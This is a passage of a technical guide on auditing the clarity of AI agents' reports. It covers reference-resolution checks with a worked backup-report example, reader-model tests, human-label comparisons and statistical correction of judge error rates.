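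Those labels can also correct the judge's estimate of the failure rate. Suppose that the judge fails 24% of 1,000 reports. On the labelled sample, it caught 60% of the reports that people failed and wrongly failed 10% of the ones that people passed. If the true failure rate is *p*, then

0.60*p* + 0.10(1 − *p*) = 0.24

which gives *p* = 28%. The judge's own figure was too low, because it missed more bad reports than it wrongly failed good ones.

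The accuracy of this estimate depends on the labels used to calculate it. If the labelled sample contained 30 bad reports, the 60% could plausibly be anything from 43% to 78%, which would put the true failure rate anywhere between 21% and 43%. Having people label more reports would narrow that range, but running the judge on another 10,000 reports would do little to narrow it.

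## Checking that every name and reference can be resolved

Checking a report's references one at a time is slower than asking a judge model for a score, but it is better at revealing terms that the reader doesn't know. For each expression that should refer to a particular thing, such as "the fix" or "Option B", the auditor checks whether the reader could tell which thing it is. If the reader always can, the report has referential precision.

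### The procedure

1. List every name, label, abbreviation, pronoun and definite phrase in order. A definite phrase begins with "the", "this" or a possessive, as in "last night's job". Phrases with "a", such as "a restart", introduce something new and can stay off the list unless they contain an abbreviation or a coined label.
2. Next to each one, write what it refers to, using only the report and what the reader already knows according to her profile. Point to the words that give the answer. An auditor who can't do this is probably using knowledge that the reader doesn't have.
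3. Mark the reference resolved if one candidate fits, ambiguous if several do, and unresolvable if none does.
4. Note whether the reader's decision depends on it.
5. Group the list by thing, and check that each thing has one name and each name belongs to one thing.

Almost any pronoun could in theory refer to several things, so step 3 needs a threshold for ambiguity. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) bases its threshold on whether a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning. A pronoun that stands for an unclear name gets the same mark as the name.

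Metropolitansky and Larson's work also helps with step 4. They break AI answers into claims for fact-checking, and they treat missing context as a problem only if adding it would change the fact-checking verdict. In their example, "John Smith supports government regulations" needs more context because he was on a podcast about electric vehicles and may oppose regulation of other things. A sentence about the decision to halt the Florida recount can leave "the court" unnamed, because only one court fits. The auditor of a report can ask whether a different interpretation would change what the requester does.

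### A worked example

Suppose that on Wednesday the agent sends the operations manager this report on the broken backup (constructed for illustration):

> The nightly backup is running again. It stopped because the stale-lock gate tripped after a crash on Monday. I cleared the gate, and last night's job finished. I have retracted the disk-space finding. I also found that the retention script deletes copies after 14 days, but the policy requires 30. The cleanup tool has no owner, so I left it alone. I have prepared two fixes. Option A adds a PID check, so a crash can't block the job again. Option B raises the limit to 30 days. The fix needs a restart, which takes the database offline for ten minutes. Please approve it before Friday night, when the script will delete the month-end copy.

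| Reference | What the manager can tell | Mark | Affects her decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nightly backup | The backup she asked about | Resolved | No |
| It (stopped) | The nightly backup | Resolved | No |
| the stale-lock gate | Nothing | Unresolvable | No |
| the gate | Nothing | Unresolvable | No |
| last night's job | Tuesday night's backup | Resolved | No |
| the disk-space finding | Nothing | Unresolvable | No |
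| the retention script | The program that deletes backup copies | Resolved | Yes |
| the policy | Her company's policy or the database supplier's | Ambiguous | Yes |
| The cleanup tool | The retention script or another program | Ambiguous | Yes |
| it (left alone) | The retention script or another program | Ambiguous | No |
| Option A | The fix that stops a crash from blocking the backup | Resolved | Yes |
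| PID | Nothing | Unresolvable | No |
| the job | The nightly backup | Resolved | Yes |
| Option B | The fix that keeps copies for 30 days | Resolved | Yes |
| the limit | The 14 days | Resolved | Yes |
| The fix | Option A, Option B or both | Ambiguous | Yes |
| the database | The one her department uses | Resolved | Yes |
| it (approve) | Option A, Option B or both | Ambiguous | Yes |
| the script | The retention script | Resolved | Yes |
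| the month-end copy | The backup from the end of last month | Resolved | Yes |

The manager can resolve 11 of the 20 references (55%), including eight of the 12 that her decision depends on (67%). She still can't act, because she doesn't know what the agent wants her to approve. If she thinks both fixes need the restart, she may put everything off until a quiet weekend, and the month-end copy will be gone by then. A report should therefore pass only if the reader can resolve every reference that her decision depends on.

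These shares are a working count, not an established metric, and they depend on how the auditor counts references. For example, an auditor who counts "the stale-lock gate" and "the gate" as one reference gets 11 out of 19, or 58%. The shares are therefore more useful for comparing two drafts that the same person has marked than for comparing agents whose reports different people have marked.

Grouping the references by what they refer to reveals more problems. The program that deletes old copies has three names: "the retention script", "the cleanup tool" and "the script". The two "fixes" later become "options", which suggests that the manager has to choose between them, although she could approve both. The backup is also called "the job", but this won't confuse her because she knows of only one job.

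The auditor can't correct the report without more information. Suppose the trace shows that the cleanup tool is the retention script, that the 30-day rule is company policy and that only Option A needs a restart. A corrected version might then be:

> The nightly backup is working again. It stopped because a crash on Monday left behind a file indicating that another backup was still running. I deleted the file, and last night's backup succeeded. I need two decisions from you. The first, which I need by Friday night, is whether to keep backup copies for 30 days, as company policy requires, instead of 14. If we stay at 14 days, the program that deletes old copies will delete the month-end copy that night. Nobody is responsible for that program, so I haven't changed it. Changing it wouldn't interrupt the database. The second decision is whether to add a check that lets the backup start after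 a crash. That decision can wait, but adding the check will take the database offline for ten minutes.

This version has 123 words, compared with 115 in the original. It leaves out the disk-space finding, which the manager never saw, and the PID (the number a computer gives to a running program), which she doesn't need to make her decision.

Neither version mentions what crashed, and the check misses this because "a crash" isn't on the list. Such gaps seem to be rare, at least in the 258 failed replies that Jiang and colleagues examined, where only 1.6% lacked a piece of background. Problems with references were far more common: 46.1% of the replies pointed to material that the requester hadn't seen, 42.2% used a label that the agent had coined, and 23.6% left an established term unexplained.

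### Coined labels and shifting names

The agent's phrase "3-submission backtest budget" puzzled even the user in whose session it came up. A backtest is a trial of a method on past data. The budget could allow three backtests for each submission, backtests for three submissions, or three submissions in total. A programmer who hadn't seen the session guessed that it was a quota on backtests per submission that rolled over the last three submissions. The user also had to ask about "end-of-episode parallelization" and "deception-affordance example".

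The auditor can test a compound label by rewriting it with a verb, as in "the agent may run three backtests for each submission". If the auditor can write two such sentences with different meanings and the report doesn't rule one out, the label is ambiguous.

Coining a label is fine if the agent explains it on the spot, but a nearby explanation can also mislead. One coding agent wrote "This is a real fleet-storm collapse" and then described what to do when most of the fleet degrades at once. The label could refer to that event. But the agent also proposed replacing many alerts with one, which programmers call collapsing them, so the label might refer to the remedy.

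Some models coin labels much more often than others. Jiang and colleagues found coined labels in 65.3% of Claude Opus 5's failed replies and in none of GPT-5.6 Sol's, though Sol had only 18. Sol more often left an established term unexplained (44.4%), so an auditor of its reports should check abbreviations most carefully.

Shifting names are another common complaint. One user found that an agent would write "the report" and then call the same thing "the document" or "the deliverable" in the next line. Another message described "the report" as "shorthand I've been using for a specific, real deliverable", so even the explanation introduced a second name. People also vary their words, often because a teacher told them not to repeat themselves. But in a technical report, a new name usually means a new thing, so the reader has to stop and work out whether there are now two things.

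### Inexact names and leftover revisions

Shorthand can be harder to detect than a coined label because it may look clear. In one session an agent gave a model's ordinary name, but the name in the settings file ended in "-visible-cot", which probably marks a version that shows its reasoning ("cot" is short for "chain of thought"). A reader who repeated the test with the ordinary name might run a different model and get a different result. The procedure would mark the short name as resolved because it identifies a model, even though it is the wrong one. Only a comparison with the trace can reveal the error. Agents should copy in full any name that somebody may have to type or search for, including names of files, models and settings.

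Leftover revisions are traces of an earlier version that the reader never saw. When one user had Claude correct a report, Claude wrote in a heading that a finding was real "but the Cause and the Lever Were Misstated". A new reader can't tell which cause or lever that was. The user replaced the heading with one that stated the finding and named the right lever. The corrected report also opened with a table called "What Changed in v3", so readers saw the old results before any explanation of the subject.

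The description "All 8 steps run end-to-end" is another leftover, although every reference in it is clear. A reader can find the eight steps but may wonder why anyone would doubt that they all run. The auditor can catch such cases by adding words such as "now", "still", "no longer", "corrected" and an emphatic "all" to the list. Each implies an earlier state or an expectation, which the auditor writes down. "The nightly backup is running again" passes because the manager knows that it had stopped, but "I have retracted the disk-space finding" fails because the manager didn't know about the finding.

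Some readers saw the first version and need to know what changed. A short list of changes at the end helps them without confusing anyone else.

### Scoring references in summaries

Researchers who evaluate automatic summaries ran into these problems long before AI agents existed. In the 2000s, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the Document Understanding Conferences, where research groups tested their summarization programs on the same news articles. Many of the programs copied sentences from the articles, so a summary could begin with "He resigned" if the program hadn't copied the sentence that named the man.

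In NIST (2007), assessors scored each summary from 1 to 5 for referential clarity, with separate scores for grammar, repetition, focus and structure. Referential clarity meant that it should be "easy to identify who or what the pronouns and noun phrases" refer to. Under the assessors' instructions, a reference was also unclear if the reader could identify a person or thing but not its role in the story. By that standard, if an agent reporting on a backup correctly names a second server, it must also explain what that server has to do with the backup.

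One score for a whole summary doesn't show which reference failed. *LQVSumm*, by Friedrich, Valeeva and Palmer, marks individual faults, such as pronouns with nothing to refer to, in about 2,000 automatic summaries. The annotators agreed well for such an open-ended task. This is a precedent for marking references one by one, though a label invented by an agent is harder to judge than a pronoun.

### Sentences that can stand alone

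Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, studied how to rewrite a sentence so that it keeps its meaning outside its document. A new sentence *s*′ is a valid rewrite of *s* in context *c* if it meets two conditions:

- A reader can interpret *s*′ with no context at all.
- *s*′ on its own has the same truth-conditional meaning as *s* in *c*, which means that it is true in exactly the same circumstances.

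In one example, the phrase "their best result" needs to become "the Croatia national football team's best result in the FIFA World Cup".

The definition doesn't require a rewritten sentence to keep what the original implied. If someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the World Cup, the answer "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final" implies that it hasn't, but the rewrite can lose that implication. Readers can also miss what a report implies, even when every reference is clear. A manager who needs a file from last month may read "Backup copies go back 14 days" and not realise that she has lost the file.

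Annotators first decided whether small edits could make a sentence stand alone. If so, they replaced pronouns, completed names, deleted connecting phrases such as "for instance" and added missing details. In Wikipedia articles, about 30% of sentences needed no changes and more than 60% needed small edits. Small edits could not fix the other 10% or so, often because those sentences belonged to a story or relied heavily on the sentences before them. Agents' reports are probably harder to edit this way, since Choi and colleagues chose their material because it was easy to edit.

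Their annotators often disagreed about how to classify a sentence, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.51 among experts and only 0.30 among crowd workers. One reason may be that nobody told the annotators what the reader knew. For example, one annotator added that the *American Baking Competition* was a reality television series, and another did not. A reader profile should settle some of these disagreements.

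In 2026, Jiang and colleagues adapted the definition to agents by replacing the empty context with what the requester has seen. The procedure above uses their version, which suits reports better because a requester doesn't need her own request explained to her.

The auditor should accept a time expression such as "last night" only if the report has a date, because someone may open the report months after the agent wrote it. This rule is stricter than the approach of Choi and colleagues, who assume that the new reader shares the writer's time and place and so leave "thus far" unchanged. Metropolitansky and Larson's system rejected a sentence partly because it contained "as early as 10 years from now" and nothing showed when "now" was.

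### Writing the questions down first

*A Question Answering Framework for Decontextualizing User-facing Snippets from Scientific Documents* (Newman, Soldaini and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to rewrite extracts from research papers so that they make sense on their own. The method has three steps: write the questions a reader would have about the extract, find the answers in the paper, then add those answers to the extract. Square brackets mark anything added, so the reader can distinguish it from the original. An auditor who suggests corrections to an agent's report can also put them in brackets until someone has checked them against the agent's trace.

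Newman and colleagues tried the method on five computer scientists, who took an average of 299 seconds on each extract from a paper and 88 seconds on each Wikipedia sentence. Four of the five ran into chains, in which the explanation of one unfamiliar term contained another. Agents' labels can form chains too, such as when an agent explains a run by naming a settings file that it also created.

Two of the five participants didn't write down questions at first, and they left abbreviations or references unexplained because they had lost track of what needed explaining. This stopped once they wrote the questions down. The sample is too small to prove much, but the result is a reason to list every reference before judging any.

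The evidence for the automated version is weaker. Newman and colleagues report that it scored 41.7% higher than GPT-4 doing everything in one step (0.146 versus 0.103), on a measure of how closely the added words match the words people added. But text-davinci-003 scored 0.135 in one step, which reduces the improvement to 8%. When two of the researchers compared outputs, they found 38% of the three-step rewrites convincing, versus 33% of text-davinci-003's one-step rewrites, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

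These 2023 models had less trouble rewriting text than noticing what was missing and finding it. When people wrote the questions and answers, text-davinci-003's score rose to 0.527. Newer models may do better, but an auditor who uses one to suggest corrections should still check whether it has missed any references.

### How much context to add

An agent that has learned to explain its references may explain too much. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) examines the trade-off between too little and too much detail in fact-checking, where programs split a text into single claims. A claim about "Ann Jansson" is ambiguous if several people have that name. Calling her a Swedish footballer may be enough to identify her. Adding her date of birth and club makes the claim harder to check, because few documents about her will confirm every detail.

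They want a claim to identify its subject without any context, and to add as little as possible in doing so. Among the rewrites that achieve the first aim, the best one is

*m*\* = argmax |*E*(*m*)|

where *E*(*m*) is the set of documents that fully support the rewrite *m*. In other words, the best rewrite is the one that the most documents support.

In Gunjal and Durrett's method, GPT-4 Turbo first identifies the main subject of a claim, checks whether the name is ambiguous and picks a distinguishing detail, such as profession or year of birth. It then rewrites the claim using that detail. Gunjal and Durrett compared this method with two simpler ones on 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name.

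| Method | Average words per claim | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | 7.6 | 68.7% |
| Cautious rewriting | 9.9 | 73.4% |
| Two-stage method | 15.0 | 74.7% |
| Simple rewriting | 15.6 | 76.2% |

Simple rewriting had the best accuracy, so the argument for the two-stage method depends on a smaller check of 25 claims. The two-stage method added the right amount of context to 13 of them, cautious rewriting to six, and simple rewriting to four. Most of the cautious rewrites were still ambiguous, and most of the simple ones contained too much context. These counts are rough because the sample is small.

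The cautious method achieved most of the possible improvement in accuracy by adding about two words per claim. An auditor can likewise ask for the shortest description that tells the reader exactly which thing is meant. "The program that deletes old copies" is enough for the manager, and its file path and version number would only distract her.

Metropolitansky and Larson object that the two-stage method makes the model settle every ambiguity, using its general knowledge instead of the text. A model that has read about a famous Ann Jansson may choose her when the text is about someone else with that name. Similarly, an auditor who believes that most retention scripts are also cleanup tools may mark "the retention script" and "the cleanup tool" as one program, though nothing in the report supports this.

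### Sentences with two meanings

A sentence can have two meanings even when every reference in it is clear. Suppose an agent writes "I tested the backup and the restore on the old and the new server." It may have run both tests on both servers, or one test on each, which would leave two of the four combinations untested. Checking each reference won't reveal this, so the auditor should also look for sentences whose parts can be combined in more than one way.

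Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's system, looks for both kinds of ambiguity. It works through an answer in four stages:

1. It splits the answer into sentences and gives each one some of the surrounding text as context.
2. It removes anything nobody could verify, such as opinions and advice.
3. It looks for unclear references and for grammar that allows several interpretations. If the question and context don't settle the meaning, it sets the whole sentence aside, including any clear parts.
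4. It divides the remaining sentences into separate claims.

Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence that mentions "the winning project by Ryo Taniguchi", who might have created the project or only announced it. They also warn about clauses such as "highlighting the importance of mentorship" at the end of a sentence about what John emphasized. John may have made that point, or the writer may have added it. Models use many such "-ing" clauses, so the auditor should check whose point each one expresses.

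Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. About 99% of its claims followed from the original text, which matched the best of the other systems. It was better than the others at keeping verifiable information and leaving out the rest (87.9% accuracy against 76.9% for the next best). It was only slightly better at keeping necessary context. In a test that used Google Search for evidence, 80.6% of its claims had an acceptable result, compared with about 78% for the other systems.

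None of these figures measures how well Claimify detects ambiguity, and Metropolitansky and Larson leave that to future work. An auditor who uses a similar tool should test it on sentences that people have already marked for ambiguity.

An auditor shouldn't discard an unclear sentence, as a fact-checker can, because the requester may have to act on it. If a report says "Please approve it before Friday night" and "it" is unclear, the requester has a deadline but doesn't know what to approve. The auditor should ask the agent what it meant, check the answer against the trace, and mark the report as failed even if the answer is reassuring.

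### What full names cost

Full names make a text longer. In Choi and colleagues' study, sentences grew by an average of 23% when people edited them to stand alone. The same increase would add 92 words to a 400-word report, or about 28 seconds of reading at 200 words a minute. If a clarifying question takes four minutes, as in the earlier comparison of reports, the extra words save as much time as they take when they prevent about one question in every nine reports. The actual increase should be smaller, since a report can explain a term once and then use it freely.

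In another part of the study, people compared two answers to the same question, one an original sentence and the other that sentence with added context. They preferred the version with context 730 times and the original 426 times, and had no preference 364 times. Some people consistently chose the shorter answer. People liked added context least when it was irrelevant to the question. For example, when the question was when "The Rising of the Moon" was written, they didn't want to be told which battle the ballad describes.

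Experts may find the full explanation a nuisance. Newman and colleagues note that "What is ROUGE score?" is a poor question for someone who works on automatic summaries, because ROUGE is a standard measure in that field. The engineer also needs the exact term "stale lock file" to search the logs. If both he and the manager will read the report, the agent can write "a file indicating that another backup was still running (a stale lock file)" at the first mention. After that, it should use the same name each time.

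The check is also slow. At the rate in the worked example, a 400-word report contains about 70 references. If each takes 15 seconds, one report takes about 17 minutes and a sample of 323 reports takes about 94 hours. A random subset of 50 would take about 15 hours, which is more realistic. A language model can save some of that time by listing the references, but a person who fits the reader profile should still mark them.

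## Testing the report on a reader who has not seen the work

A list of references shows where a reader could get lost. The auditor can test whether a reader does get lost by giving the report to someone who knows what the requester knows but hasn't seen the trace, then asking that person questions about it. A language model can also be the test reader. It costs less than a person, but the auditor then has to find out how often it misjudges a report.

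### Writing the questions

The questions should come from the decision that the requester has to make, and the auditor should write them before opening the report. Questions written from the report can cover only what is in it, so they would never reveal that the agent left out a warning. Someone who has checked the trace should supply the correct answers. For the operations manager and Wednesday's report on the broken backup, four questions might be enough (constructed for illustration):

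| Question | Correct answer | Mistake it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Did last night's backup succeed? | Yes | She thinks the backups are still failing |
| What do you have to decide by Friday night? | Whether to keep copies for 30 days | She thinks the deadline applies to both changes |
| Which change takes the database offline? | Only the check that lets the backup start after a crash | She puts off both changes to avoid the interruption |
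| What will happen if you do nothing this week? | A program will delete the month-end copy | She thinks she can safely wait |

The manager could probably answer the first and last questions from the original report, but she would have to guess at the other two because of its ambiguous references. She could answer all four from the corrected version.

A question shouldn't repeat the report's wording. If the auditor asks what tripped after the crash, the manager can copy "the stale-lock gate" from the page without knowing what it is. "What would happen to the backups after another crash?" is a better question, because she has to understand the explanation to answer it.

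In a multiple-choice test, the wrong options should be mistakes that a reader might make. *ReLay* (2026), a study of medical summaries for the public, had GPT-4o write ten questions with plausible wrong options for each research abstract. Three medical annotators then picked four of the ten. They kept questions about why the study was done and what it found, and dropped questions about details of method that matter less to a lay reader. Some questions tested recall and others deeper understanding.

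A reader could answer every *ReLay* question from the summary alone. That suits a test of wording, but an agent's report may also lack something the requester needs, so the auditor should offer "the report doesn't say" as an option. This also gives an honest reader an alternative to guessing, which matters in short tests because someone who guesses on three questions with four options each has a 16% chance of getting at least two right.

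A reader test should separate questions about understanding from questions about difficulty. The survey in *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (2025) had eight questions about the information in a hospital discharge summary and two about how hard the summary seemed. But one of the eight was "Do you know your diagnosis?", and a patient could answer yes and be wrong. Asking the patient to name the diagnosis would show whether they know it.

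An auditor comparing two drafts of a report needs different readers for each, because anyone who has read the first will find the second easier to follow.

### Why answers are better evidence than ratings

Test readers' ratings of a report's clarity are easier to collect than their answers to questions about it, but the ratings may not match how well they answer. In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) collected both, and the two led to different conclusions.

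Guo and colleagues took 50 biomedical abstracts that already had a plain-language summary written by a person, and had GPT-4 write six more summaries of each abstract. Four of the prompts each stressed one quality (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness), one stressed all four, and one stressed none. They recruited 150 readers in the United States through Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, excluding anyone with medical training or graduate courses in biology. Each reader saw only one version of a summary and didn't know who or what had written it.

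The participants answered three multiple-choice questions about the study's motivation, methods and main results. The questions were the same for all seven versions. Another model, Llama 3, wrote them so that GPT-4 would have no advantage from its own phrasing. People then reviewed them. Participants also rated the summary from 1 to 5 for simplicity and coherence. After the summary disappeared from the screen, they wrote down what they remembered. Finally, they compared the summary with the abstract and gave three more ratings.

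Across 1,346 complete responses, participants rated GPT-4's summaries about as highly as the human ones. The only significant difference was that GPT-4's summaries scored lower for background information when they were written to be informative. But participants answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human summaries. Free recall did not differ significantly, although the paper's discussion implies that recall was also better after the human summaries.

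Two other measures would also have misled an auditor. GPT-4's summaries scored as easier to read than the human ones on three readability formulas, and the summaries GPT-4 wrote when told to be simple got the lowest ratings for simplicity.

The study doesn't show that GPT-4's wording caused the wrong answers. If Llama 3 wrote the questions from the human summaries, GPT-4's versions may have lost marks for leaving out a fact rather than for explaining it badly. Guo and colleagues say they don't know which features of the human summaries helped. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the gap may have changed. The lesson about measurement depends less on the model, because the same people gave both the ratings and the answers.

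Ratings weakly predict how many questions readers answer correctly. In the 459 responses that passed stricter quality checks, a rating one standard deviation higher went with roughly 4 to 5 percentage points more correct answers, or about one extra correct answer in every seven three-question tests. An auditor could use low ratings to choose which reports to examine first, but shouldn't use average ratings to decide which of two agents writes more clearly.

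Participants' self-ratings were also unreliable. Those who claimed to be experts on a summary's topic had the lowest accuracy of any group. Since Guo and colleagues had excluded people with medical training, some of these "experts" may have been answering without reading carefully. An auditor should choose test readers by their occupation rather than by how much they say they know.

Guo and colleagues also tried ten automatic measures, and only one predicted the participants' answers after correction for the number of tests. This measure, QAEval, generates questions from a reference text and checks whether a model can find the answers in the summary. Two measures of coherence came very close to passing the same test, so the result is only limited evidence for question answering over other measures. It is still a reason to try a model that has to find answers instead of one that gives a score.

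### A model in the requester's place

Jiang and colleagues built their reader model on this idea. It uses Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. The prompt tells it that it is the person who made the requests, with a professional background in the field. It gets the requester's files, the conversation so far and the agent's latest reply, but not the rest of the trace. The test has two steps:

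1. The model lists the questions that the requester would need answered in order to understand the reply. Each one has to concern a definition, a reference or missing background, and has to point to a short phrase copied from the reply. The model also copies out the sentence that best answers the requester's latest message, or writes "NONE".
2. In a separate call, the model looks for an answer to each question, first near the phrase, then in the rest of the reply, then in the files and earlier conversation. It may not use its own knowledge, and it must quote a sentence that supports the answer.

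A question without a quoted answer counts as an information gap. A reply fails if it has any gaps, is in the wrong language, or contains no sentence that answers the request.

In one example, a requester asked Claude Opus 5 for promising ways to make a small model good at answering questions about long documents. After 41 tool calls, the agent replied that one method had failed exactly as "R07" described, and that another result refined "R09". The reader model could not identify either paper from the reply. A search tool had returned the two papers under these codes, which the requester had never seen.

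The quotation rule keeps the model from relying on what it learned in training. Suppose an agent writes "PID" to the operations manager, and the first step includes a question about the term. The model then has to quote a definition from something she has seen. If there is none, "PID" counts as a gap.

Ordinary software corrects some of the first step's mistakes. It compares the reply with the agent's private material and adds a question for any identifier, such as "R07", that appears in both but not in anything the requester had already seen. It also drops questions about file names and paths, because the requester can open those files. An auditor who has only the report can't make this comparison, so the reader model will probably miss more labels.

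The first step deliberately excludes requests for more detail. If an agent tells the manager that a repair will take the database offline but not for how long, the reader model shouldn't count the missing duration as a gap, even though the manager may need it to decide. An auditor can check for such omissions by adding the questions written for human readers to the second step, so that the model has to find and quote the answers to those as well. Jiang and colleagues didn't test this combination.

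### How often the agents' replies failed

The overall failure rate in Jiang and colleagues' study was 54%, and the table gives the rate for each agent. The agents' instructions did not describe the reader or specify a style.

| Agent | Replies that failed | 95% interval | Replies with an information gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 82% | 75–90% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 65% | 53–77% | 63% |
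| MiniMax M3 | 53% | 37–70% | 37% |
| GLM-5.3 | 52% | 43–60% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 42–62% | 43% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 50% | 33–67% | 42% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48% | 38–57% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 22–42% | 20% |

The order of the five agents between 48% and 53% means little, because their intervals overlap almost completely. The difference between Opus 5 and Sol is much too large to be chance, and length doesn't explain it, since their median reply lengths were 2,645 and 2,552 characters. Opus 5 did more work before replying, with a median of five tool-calling turns compared with Sol's one, but the gap remains among replies that followed three or more of these turns, where Opus 5 failed 89% of the time and Sol 54%.

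Of the 258 failed replies, 222 had at least one information gap, 73 didn't answer the request and 17 were in the wrong language. Some failed in more than one way. In 128 of the 222, the first gap came in the first third of the reply, so a requester who stopped reading there would miss most of the content.

Agents had often been using the coined labels for some time. Jiang and colleagues traced 198 of them and found that 24% first appeared in a file the agent had written and 23% in notes carried over from an earlier session. An auditor who gives a test reader the agent's notes as background would therefore miss many of the failures.

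### Comparing the reader model with people

Jiang and colleagues' five annotators (Fleiss' kappa 0.63) labelled 300 replies, using the same material that the reader model had. The reader model's verdict compares with the majority's as follows:

| | Reader model: fail | Reader model: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of people: fail | 171 | 20 | 191 |
| Majority of people: pass | 34 | 75 | 109 |
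| Total | 205 | 95 | 300 |

The two agreed on 246 replies, or 82%, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.60. Each annotator's kappa with the majority of the other four was between 0.57 and 0.68, so by this measure the reader model was about as good as a single annotator.

The reader model's verdicts differed from the majority's mostly on replies where the annotators disagreed with one another. The model failed 94% of the replies that all five annotators failed and 19% of those that none of them failed. When two of the five failed a reply, the model failed it half the time.

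The majority failed 26% of replies in which the reader model found no gap, 71% of those with one gap and 94% of those with two or more. One gap is therefore a good reason to have a person look at the report, and two or more are usually enough to fail it.

The majority failed 28 of the 108 replies with no gap (26%), but the reader model had already caught eight of those 28 because they didn't answer the request or were in the wrong language. That leaves 20 bad replies among the 95 that the reader model passed, or 21%. If an auditor relied on the reader model alone, about one in five of the approved reports would still be unusable.

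Jiang and colleagues don't say what was wrong with those 20 replies, but the design of the test suggests some possibilities. Every question has to point to a short phrase, so the test isn't suited to a paragraph whose terms are all familiar but whose argument is hard to follow. A model can also search a long reply without getting tired, while the annotators read it once. The reader model may also miss places where a person would need help, since it found only 61% of the phrases that a majority of annotators had marked as obstacles.

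It did better at checking whether a reply answered the request, agreeing with the annotators' majority on 290 of the 300 replies. An auditor can trust that part of the verdict more than a finding of no gaps.

All of these figures apply to one kind of reader. The annotators had research backgrounds in fields such as artificial intelligence and financial technology, and the prompt describes a requester who knows the field. An auditor can rewrite the prompt to describe a manager who has never studied databases, but would need new labels from such managers, because nobody has tested how well the model imitates them.

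### Correcting the failure rate for the reader model's mistakes

The auditor can correct the failure rate for the reader model's mistakes in the same way as for a judge model's. Sensitivity is the share of bad reports that the reader model fails, here 171/191 or 0.895. Specificity is the share of good reports that it passes, here 75/109 or 0.688. The failures it observes are a mixture of the bad reports it caught and the good ones it wrongly failed:

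observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for verdicts by language models. In the main study, 54% of replies failed, so the formula gives an estimate of (0.54 + 0.688 − 1)/(0.895 + 0.688 − 1), or about 39%.

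This correction is large and very uncertain. The 95% interval, which allows for chance in both the 480 replies and the 300 labels, runs from roughly 24% to 53%. Much of the uncertainty comes from the denominator, which ranges from 0 for a reader model that guesses to 1 for a perfect one. Here it is 0.58, so an error of one point in the observed rate becomes 1.7 points in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small.

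The formula also assumes that the reader model makes mistakes at the same rate on the new reports as on the labelled ones. For example, the reader model failed 30% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies, but it wrongly failed 31% of the good replies in the labelled set. Sol's corrected failure rate is therefore about −2%, which is impossible. Chance may explain part of this, since Sol wrote only 60 replies. The reader model may also raise fewer false alarms about Sol, which never coined a label in its failed replies, than about the other agents.

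Another check by Jiang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Annotators labelled 83 further replies, written without special instructions, and failed 52% of them on average. The reader model failed 51%. Correcting the model's figure with the error rates from the 300 replies would give 33%, much further from the annotators' figure. With only 83 replies, this could be partly chance, but it is a good reason not to report 39% as the true failure rate in the main study. The evidence is consistent with a rate anywhere from about a quarter to a little over half.

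*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to report such an estimate. It used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made the same point, and checked the model on 164 labelled pairs. To get an interval, it drew a random sample of papers 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for sensitivity and specificity and applying the formula. It notes that none of the labelled pairs compared comments from two human reviewers, so the assumption that the model makes the same mistakes on such pairs is plausible but untested. An auditor can use the same method with projects in place of papers, but should estimate the error rates from labelled reports chosen at random from those under audit, rather than take them from a published study.

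### Text that models can read and people can't

The main objection to a reader model is that models and people misunderstand different things. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) provide the most striking evidence for this in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*. They told models to compress documents for another language model instead of a person, keeping every detail but ignoring the grammar of any one language. The result, which they call BabelTele, mixes languages, abbreviations, emoji and mathematical symbols. In a compressed court judgment, "Δ1 lend qual=>Joint liab" means that the first defendant let others trade on its business qualification and so shares their liability.

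Zhu and colleagues gave university students and Gemini 3.1 Pro ten long passages, either in the original or compressed into BabelTele, with three multiple-choice questions on each. The students found the compressed text harder and answered less accurately, while Gemini's accuracy stayed high. By one readability formula, 80% of the words in BabelTele were difficult, compared with 36% in the originals. Ten passages are too few to measure the gap precisely, but it is obvious from a page of BabelTele that the gap exists.

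A model can sometimes understand compressed text that another model wrote. In a larger test with 214 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 94.9% correctly from the original passages and 94.4% from versions that GPT-5.4 had compressed, but only 76.6% from versions that Kimi had compressed. A reader model from another developer may therefore understand passages that would confuse a person.

The same thing could happen with a more ordinary text. Suppose an auditor gives a reader model the dense version of the backup report and asks whether the backups could stop again. The model can answer yes and quote "recurrence path still open" as its evidence. The answer is right and the quotation is real, but the manager still wouldn't have understood the phrase.

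Models can also have trouble with text that people find easy. Anschütz, Damaratskaya and colleagues, in *(Dis)improved?!*, found that language models performed significantly worse on simplified English text, although simplification generally helps people. In one example, a model classified the tone of a sentence about a factory as neutral, but as positive when "operates" was changed to "works". A reader model might therefore fail a report because of plain wording that a person added to help the requester.

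A weaker model is a poor stand-in for the manager, who lacks background rather than ability. The model may correctly interpret "PID", a term she doesn't know, and still mix up two deadlines that she would easily keep apart.

### How far validation and quotations answer the objection

Jiang and colleagues don't discuss BabelTele, but two of their methods answer this objection. They compared the reader model's verdicts with people's, and they made the model quote its evidence.

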